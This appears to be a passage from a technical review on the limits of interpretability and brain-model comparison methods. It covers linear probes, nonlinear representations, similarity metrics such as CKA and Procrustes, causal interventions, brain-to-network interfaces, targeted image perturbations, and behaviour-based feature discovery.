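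When a linear probe fails, the researcher has not found a weighted sum of the layer's activity that recovers the feature. If there were plenty of examples and the penalty on the weights was small, the failure also limits what the next layer can do, because each of its units starts with a weighted sum too. But the activity may still contain the feature in another form. A linear regression from the MLP's input bits would explain none of the hard feature's variance, although those bits determine the feature completely and the network later computes it. A more flexible probe could recover the feature from those bits, but only by computing it itself, which is the drawback described earlier.

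A probe may also fail because it had too few examples. Even in the set of about 247,000 activity patterns that Engels and colleagues used, a feature that appears once in 100,000 words would occur only two or three times. A transformer has separate activity at every layer and every position in the text, so a feature missing from one place may be easy to read from another.

### Networks that store information by size

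Nonlinear representations occur in trained networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them. After the last symbol, each network had to hold the whole sequence in a single pattern of activity. The smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95% of sequences without error, and those with 128 units or more were essentially perfect.

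The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions. To test this, they searched for such directions and replaced the activity along them with activity from another sequence. If they were right, the network should repeat the original sequence with only the chosen symbols changed. They also tried directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Neither kind of direction worked in the smallest networks.

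Those networks appeared to distinguish positions by the size of the signal. In a simplified version, a system would store the digits 4, 7 and 2 as the single number 4.72. To read the second digit, it would identify the 4, subtract it and multiply the remainder by ten. If all digits are equally likely, the second digit accounts for about 1% of the variance in the stored number and the third for about 0.01%, yet the system needs all three equally. A linear readout of the stored number would explain only about 1% of the variance in the second digit.

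Csordás and colleagues tested this hypothesis by replacing one symbol's pattern with another's at the scale for its position. The table shows how often each kind of change had the intended effect:

| Units in the network | Directions for single symbols | Directions for pairs | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
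| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The search doesn't seem to have caused the failures at the top of the table, since it succeeded on small networks trained slightly differently. A researcher who looked only for linear features in the 64-unit network would have found no trace of the individual symbols, even though the network repeated 97% of sequences correctly.

The larger networks support the other side, since they stored the symbols along separate directions once they had enough room. Language models also provide a good deal of evidence for linear features. Engels and colleagues cite many studies that found directions for particular concepts and changed a model's behaviour by intervening on them. SAEs account for much of the variance with sums of directions. Some reported exceptions are mild. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle,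 which takes two dimensions instead of one, but a linear probe can still read it easily.

Csordás and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some features linearly, from a strong one, that they represent all features linearly. The weak hypothesis is well supported, but their small networks are a counterexample to the strong one. It is harder to judge how far large language models depart from the strong hypothesis, because most causal studies intervene only on linear features and so would not find nonlinear ones.

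### Claims about whole models

A high share of variance explained is poor evidence that researchers have fully understood a model, and so is matching the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. They would have better evidence if they also measured the explanation's error outside the largest components and compared the explanation with the original model on inputs chosen to differ from those used to build it. Even then, they should claim to understand the model only on the kinds of input they tested.

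Claims that a model lacks a feature need more care than claims that it has one. If a latent responds to a property on new inputs and changing it alters the model's behaviour as expected, errors elsewhere in the SAE don't invalidate that finding. But an SAE may have no matching latent because the feature is rare, weak, split among many latents or nonlinear. If a linear probe of one layer fails on 10,000 balanced examples, a researcher can reasonably say that no linear readout of that layer recovered the property. To say that the model doesn't represent the property, the researcher would also have to rule out other layers and other formats.

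## Whether interventions, other metrics and behaviour can fill the gap

If a similarity score gives too much weight to large signals, the simplest remedy is to use a different score. Researchers can also intervene on the system, feed one system's activity into another, choose more revealing stimuli, or work backwards from behaviour. These remedies recover some of what regression and RSA miss, but most can only test features someone has already thought of.

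### Other metrics

To study what produces a high similarity score, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, adjusted random numbers until they closely matched recordings from monkeys on a chosen measure. As the score rose, they checked how well a decoder could read the monkey's task from the artificial data. In one of the five datasets, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when the artificial data scored close to 1 on CKA, a decoder recovered less information from it about which property the monkey was attending to than from the real neurons. The same happened when the similarity measure was ordinary linear regression.

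Angular Procrustes did better. This measure rotates one system's patterns to fit the other's as closely as possible, then scores the remaining mismatch. To explain the difference, Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens when a researcher replaces one principal component of a dataset with noise of the same variance and compares the result with the original. If λₖ is the variance of that component, the scores are approximately

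CKA = 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

NBS = 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ

Procrustes = 1 − (2/π) arccos(NBS)

where NBS, normalised Bures similarity, is a close relative of both. In the apple example, replacing ripeness with noise gives these scores:

| Variance of colour and ripeness | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 99 and 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

A researcher would notice the loss of ripeness with angular Procrustes and almost certainly overlook it with CKA. But angular Procrustes still gives more weight to larger signals. In the first row, replacing colour instead of ripeness would lower the Procrustes score to 0.06.

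Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, also favour Procrustes. They tested whether measures respond when important directions are deleted and when performance on unfamiliar data differs, without reacting too much to a network's random starting weights. CKA and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) often did badly, while Procrustes did consistently well. CKA was insensitive to all but the largest components, and CCA may give too much weight to small ones that mostly reflect the starting weights.

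Procrustes is therefore a sensible compromise, but its scores need interpreting case by case. Cloos and colleagues found that a score of 0.5 could be good for one monkey dataset, while another required more than 0.8 before the artificial data carried the task information. Their artificial data are also a severe test, since ordinary networks aren't trained to maximise their similarity to a brain. The results show that a high score can occur without the task information, but they don't show that this is common.

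Other metrics depend on variance in less obvious ways. In the apple example, cosine distance gave ripeness no more weight than squared distance did. Soft matching distance pairs individual units across systems instead of allowing any rotation, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that it still relies on measures such as the correlation between units. Suppose a neuron responds with 3c + r. Its correlation with a unit that responds only to colour is 3/√10, or about 0.95, so the two would appear to match closely even though the second has no information about ripeness. Matching units would help if ripeness had its own neuron, but in the MLP even the units that carried the hard feature usually carried a stronger signal for the easy one.

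Whitening the activity gives every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance. This would make the MLP's two features equal, but it would not make the hard one prominent. The last hidden layer has 64 units, so if the activity varies at least slightly in all 64 directions, each feature can explain at most 1/64 of the whitened variance, or 1.6%. The hard feature explained about 5% before whitening. Its share would fall because the 62 directions that don't affect the output would count as much as the two that do.

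### Interventions that miss a mechanism

An intervention can show that a system uses a feature, which no similarity score can do. But the researcher has to choose what to change, and Lampinen and colleagues note that the candidates usually come from regression, PCA or clustering. Someone who had found only the MLP's first principal component could change it and flip all the network's answers about the easy feature. That would be strong evidence about half of what the network does, but it wouldn't show them what to change to test the other half.

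Interventions can also miss a mechanism when a system has more than one way to produce the same behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example of what philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but stopping Suzy wouldn't have saved the bottle, because Billy's rock would have broken it instead.

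Suppose a monkey can judge ripeness by smell or by sight. Let a be the smell signal and b the sight signal, each +1 for ripe and −1 for unripe. The smell signal blocks the other whenever it is active, so the drive to eat is

5a if a is active, and 3b if a is silent

and the monkey eats when the drive is positive. For a ripe apple, a researcher could get these results:

| Intervention | Drive to eat | Choice |
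|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Eats |
| Reverse the smell signal | −5 | Refuses |
| Reverse the sight signal | 5 | Eats |
| Silence the smell signal | 3 | Eats |
| Silence smell and reverse sight | −3 | Refuses |

Reversing the smell signal changes the monkey's choice, while reversing the sight signal does not. Silencing smell shows that the monkey can also judge ripeness without it. A researcher who only reversed the signals would miss this and conclude that the monkey judges ripeness by smell alone. Finding out what the monkey uses instead requires intervening on both signals at once.

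The first conclusion is correct for ordinary trials, because the monkey doesn't use sight on them, but it wrongly predicts that a monkey with a blocked nose couldn't tell ripe apples from unripe ones. Language models have similar backups. Mueller cites work by Wang and colleagues and by McGrath and colleagues on components that matter only after a researcher disables others.

If both rocks hit the bottle together, removing either one makes no difference. Mueller calls this overdetermination. Suppose now that a and b are each 1 for ripe and 0 for unripe, neither blocks the other, and the monkey eats with probability

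1 / (1 + e^(4 − 8a − 8b))

It eats more than 99.99% of the time when both signals are present and 98.2% of the time when only one is. A researcher who removed one signal at a time and counted only effects of at least five percentage points would therefore discard both. But adding either signal when both are absent raises the probability of eating from 1.8% to 98.2%. Mueller therefore recommends switching components on as well as off.

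Testing every combination would be much harder. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups. Mueller suggests searching step by step, by disabling the components already found and looking for new effects. He acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to an output, their effects usually add up, so each one is detectable. Still, he argues against accepting a few missed causes, because networks may store some kinds of feature redundantly more often than others. If so, interventions would be biased against those kinds, regardless of how much variance they carry.

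Measuring only the final output can also hide intermediate steps. Marks and colleagues had found a feature in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that helps continue numbered lists, but they found nothing that produced it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature's activity instead of the final output. He found detectors for particular numbers, which fed detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences. This kind of search suits a hard feature that a network builds in stages, but keeping every local effect would soon produce a diagram too large to understand.

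### Feeding brain activity into a network

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, tested whether brain activity could replace the activity in a layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network that recognises objects in photographs. They reasoned that if a layer does the same job as V4, the network should answer "car" when that layer is given activity recorded from V4 while a monkey looks at a car.

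The researchers first fitted a linear map W from brain activity to a layer's activity, using images shown to both. For a new image, they translated the brain response x and ran only the rest of the network, g:

answer = g(Wx)

This has an advantage over predicting the brain from the network because the map can put a large weight on a small brain signal, as a decoder can, and the score depends on the network's output rather than on how much brain activity is explained.

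Studies based on shared variance had usually matched early visual areas to early network layers and late areas to late layers. Sexton and Love found the same pattern when they applied such an analysis to macaque recordings. But when they used brain activity to drive the network, activity from every region worked best in the later layers. This held for V4 and IT in the macaques and for two human fMRI datasets, in which even V1 activity could drive recognition above chance.

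V1 therefore seems to carry information about object categories, even though simpler visual properties account for most of its activity. Standard classifiers trained directly on the fMRI data performed at chance, but they had very little training data. One dataset had only two images for each of its 958 categories, whereas VGG-16 had already learned about objects from around a million photographs.

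Sexton and Love suggest that IT sends category information back to earlier areas. In the macaque recordings, V4's firing rates predicted later firing in IT before IT's predicted later firing in V4. When they instead measured how well each area could drive the network, IT predicted V4 first. This timing fits their proposal, although one area can predict another without causing its activity to change.

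One objection is that late layers are an easier target because they require less of the fine detail that brain recordings often lack. Sexton and Love tested for a built-in preference for late layers by feeding in a compressed version of the images' pixels. This worked best in the earliest layers, so the method does not favour late layers with every kind of data. But the pixel values had no measurement noise, so poor recordings could still explain part of the result. The experiment is better evidence that early brain areas contain category information than that they work like late layers.

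It also doesn't show whether the brain uses this information, because the researchers changed activity only in the network. A region with only spill-over activity, like the one described earlier, could still drive the network. A feature that VGG-16 doesn't need to name objects, such as how quickly something is approaching, cannot improve the score.

To test whether a list of features is complete, a researcher would have to rebuild a region's activity from those features alone, write the rebuilt pattern into the brain in place of the original, and check whether the animal kept all its abilities. Losing any ability would suggest that the list is missing something. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they replace a network's activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Prince and colleagues note that lesions, electrical stimulation, drugs and optogenetics, which controls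 neurons with light, are all costly and difficult to use in brains. Most such experiments silence or excite groups of neurons, which is far cruder than writing in a chosen pattern.

### Tiny changes to an image

Researchers can intervene on the stimulus much more easily. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested how far a tiny change to an image could shift an encoding model's prediction. They built encoding models from 14 standard networks and from versions of the network ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained to withstand such changes. They used ridge regression to link each network to fMRI responses from four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. The voxels came from regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places.

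For each voxel, the researchers looked for the change δ that moved the predicted response r furthest:

sensitivity = max |r(x + δ) − r(x)|, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image and ε limits the size of the change. Most tests used ε = 5, and pilot data suggested people could not detect changes that small. The researchers ran nearly two million of these searches.

The models predicted responses about equally well, and the normalised variance between their scores was only 0.001. Their sensitivity to small image changes differed much more. In standard models, an invisible change to a face image could move the predicted response to the opposite extreme, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The adversarially trained models were far more stable, despite similar accuracy.

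An image change designed for one standard model also had little effect on the others. The image directions that most affected each model's predictions for 50 voxels showed almost no overlap between standard models, so even when models had nearly identical scores, their predictions depended on different details of the images. Adversarially trained models had more in common with each other, and changes designed for them transferred better.

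When the researchers allowed larger changes to the images, the adversarially trained models also produced recognisable ones. Changes meant to raise or lower the face area's response made images look more or less face-like. Those meant to raise the place area's response turned people into parts of the background. McNeal and Ratan Murty take this as a sign that these models are closer to the brain.

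The experiment gives strong evidence that the standard models are fragile, but the claim about the brain is a prediction, because nobody viewed the altered images in a scanner. Testing it would require new recordings. The researchers assume that brain responses barely change when people can't see a difference, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how voxels respond to this kind of targeted noise.

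Stability is also a poor test of whether a model is complete. A model with no ripeness feature can't react to a change in ripeness, so leaving that feature out can make the model look more stable. Recovering a feature that is weak in the network requires large weights, which can make predictions more sensitive. In the MLP, for example, flipping the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping the easy one. A researcher who always chose the least sensitive model might therefore choose one that ignores weak features.

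### Stimuli that separate similar models

Researchers can also choose images for which rival models make different predictions. Suppose one model predicts that a neuron's response to an apple is 3c and another predicts 3c + r, where c is colour and r is ripeness. Across a random set of apples, the two predictions correlate at 0.95, so noisy data may not distinguish the models. If the researchers show only red apples, the first model predicts no variation in response, while the second predicts variation due entirely to ripeness, which accounted for only 10% of its predicted variance in the random set.

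This deals with the weighting problem by holding the large feature constant instead of correcting for it afterwards. It doesn't remove the noise, so the researcher still needs enough trials to detect a small response. It also requires at least one model that includes ripeness, because otherwise there would be no reason for the models' predictions about red apples to differ.

McNeal and Ratan Murty describe tests by Berardino and colleagues and by Feather and colleagues that compare pairs of models using specially calculated image distortions. They also describe work by Guo and colleagues and by Gaziv and colleagues that used adversarially trained models to design visible changes intended to drive brain responses. A test of rival encoding models could combine these approaches by finding the images on which the models disagree most and showing them to a person or animal during recording. The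 result would count against at least one model even if the models scored identically on ordinary photographs.

### Starting from behaviour

Lampinen and colleagues think a fuller account of behaviour is an important part of solving the problem. Researchers would start with what the system can do, then check whether the features found so far explain all of it. A behaviour that those features don't explain is evidence that one is missing, even if the missing feature accounts for little of the variance in the system's activity.

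If the monkey in the apple example eats only ripe apples, colour predicts its choices no better than chance. A researcher who checked this would know that something was missing, even though colour explains 90% of the variance.

The MLP is an ideal case because it has only two outputs, each with two possible answers, so a complete list of its behaviours is short. If PCA has revealed only the easy feature, a researcher can hold the activity along that feature's direction constant and run the network again. The network will lose the ability to report the easy feature but should still report the hard one correctly, so another signal must carry the hard feature. A decoder trained on the network's answers about the hard feature would then find that signal's direction, and moving the activity along it would confirm that the network uses it. The researcher could also read both directions from the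 output weights.

This method requires the researcher to know less in advance than an ordinary probe does. They have to know that the first feature doesn't explain the network's second answer, but not that this answer depends on whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. It may still be difficult to work out what the answer means and how earlier layers compute it.

Nobody has a complete list of an animal's outputs. A monkey that chooses apples in a laboratory also keeps its balance, watches other monkeys, remembers where it found food and gets ready to flee. An experiment that records only whether it eats can't reveal the features that drive its other behaviour. Some may affect behaviour only days later, and others only in situations that the experiment never creates. Lampinen and colleagues recommend studying behaviour across varied settings with systematic changes. This would expose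 more of these features but couldn't guarantee finding them all.

Behaviour can also appear to be explained when it isn't. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red, colour will predict every choice, and the researcher will have no unexplained choices to investigate. The monkey that judges ripeness by smell and has sight as a backup presents the same problem. Smell accounts for all its ordinary choices, so the researcher has no reason to look for the other mechanism.

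A language model's outputs are easier to record, but there are far too many to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 words or parts of words allows about 10⁴⁷ continuations ten items long. Researchers have to group the outputs into abilities such as translating, closing brackets or recognising sarcasm, and they can easily overlook an ability that appears only after an unusual prompt. They can still use the method within a narrower task. If they study how a model closes brackets in Java, for instance, they can collect the cases in which their account predicts the wrong bracket and the model gets it right, then look for the signal that makes the difference.
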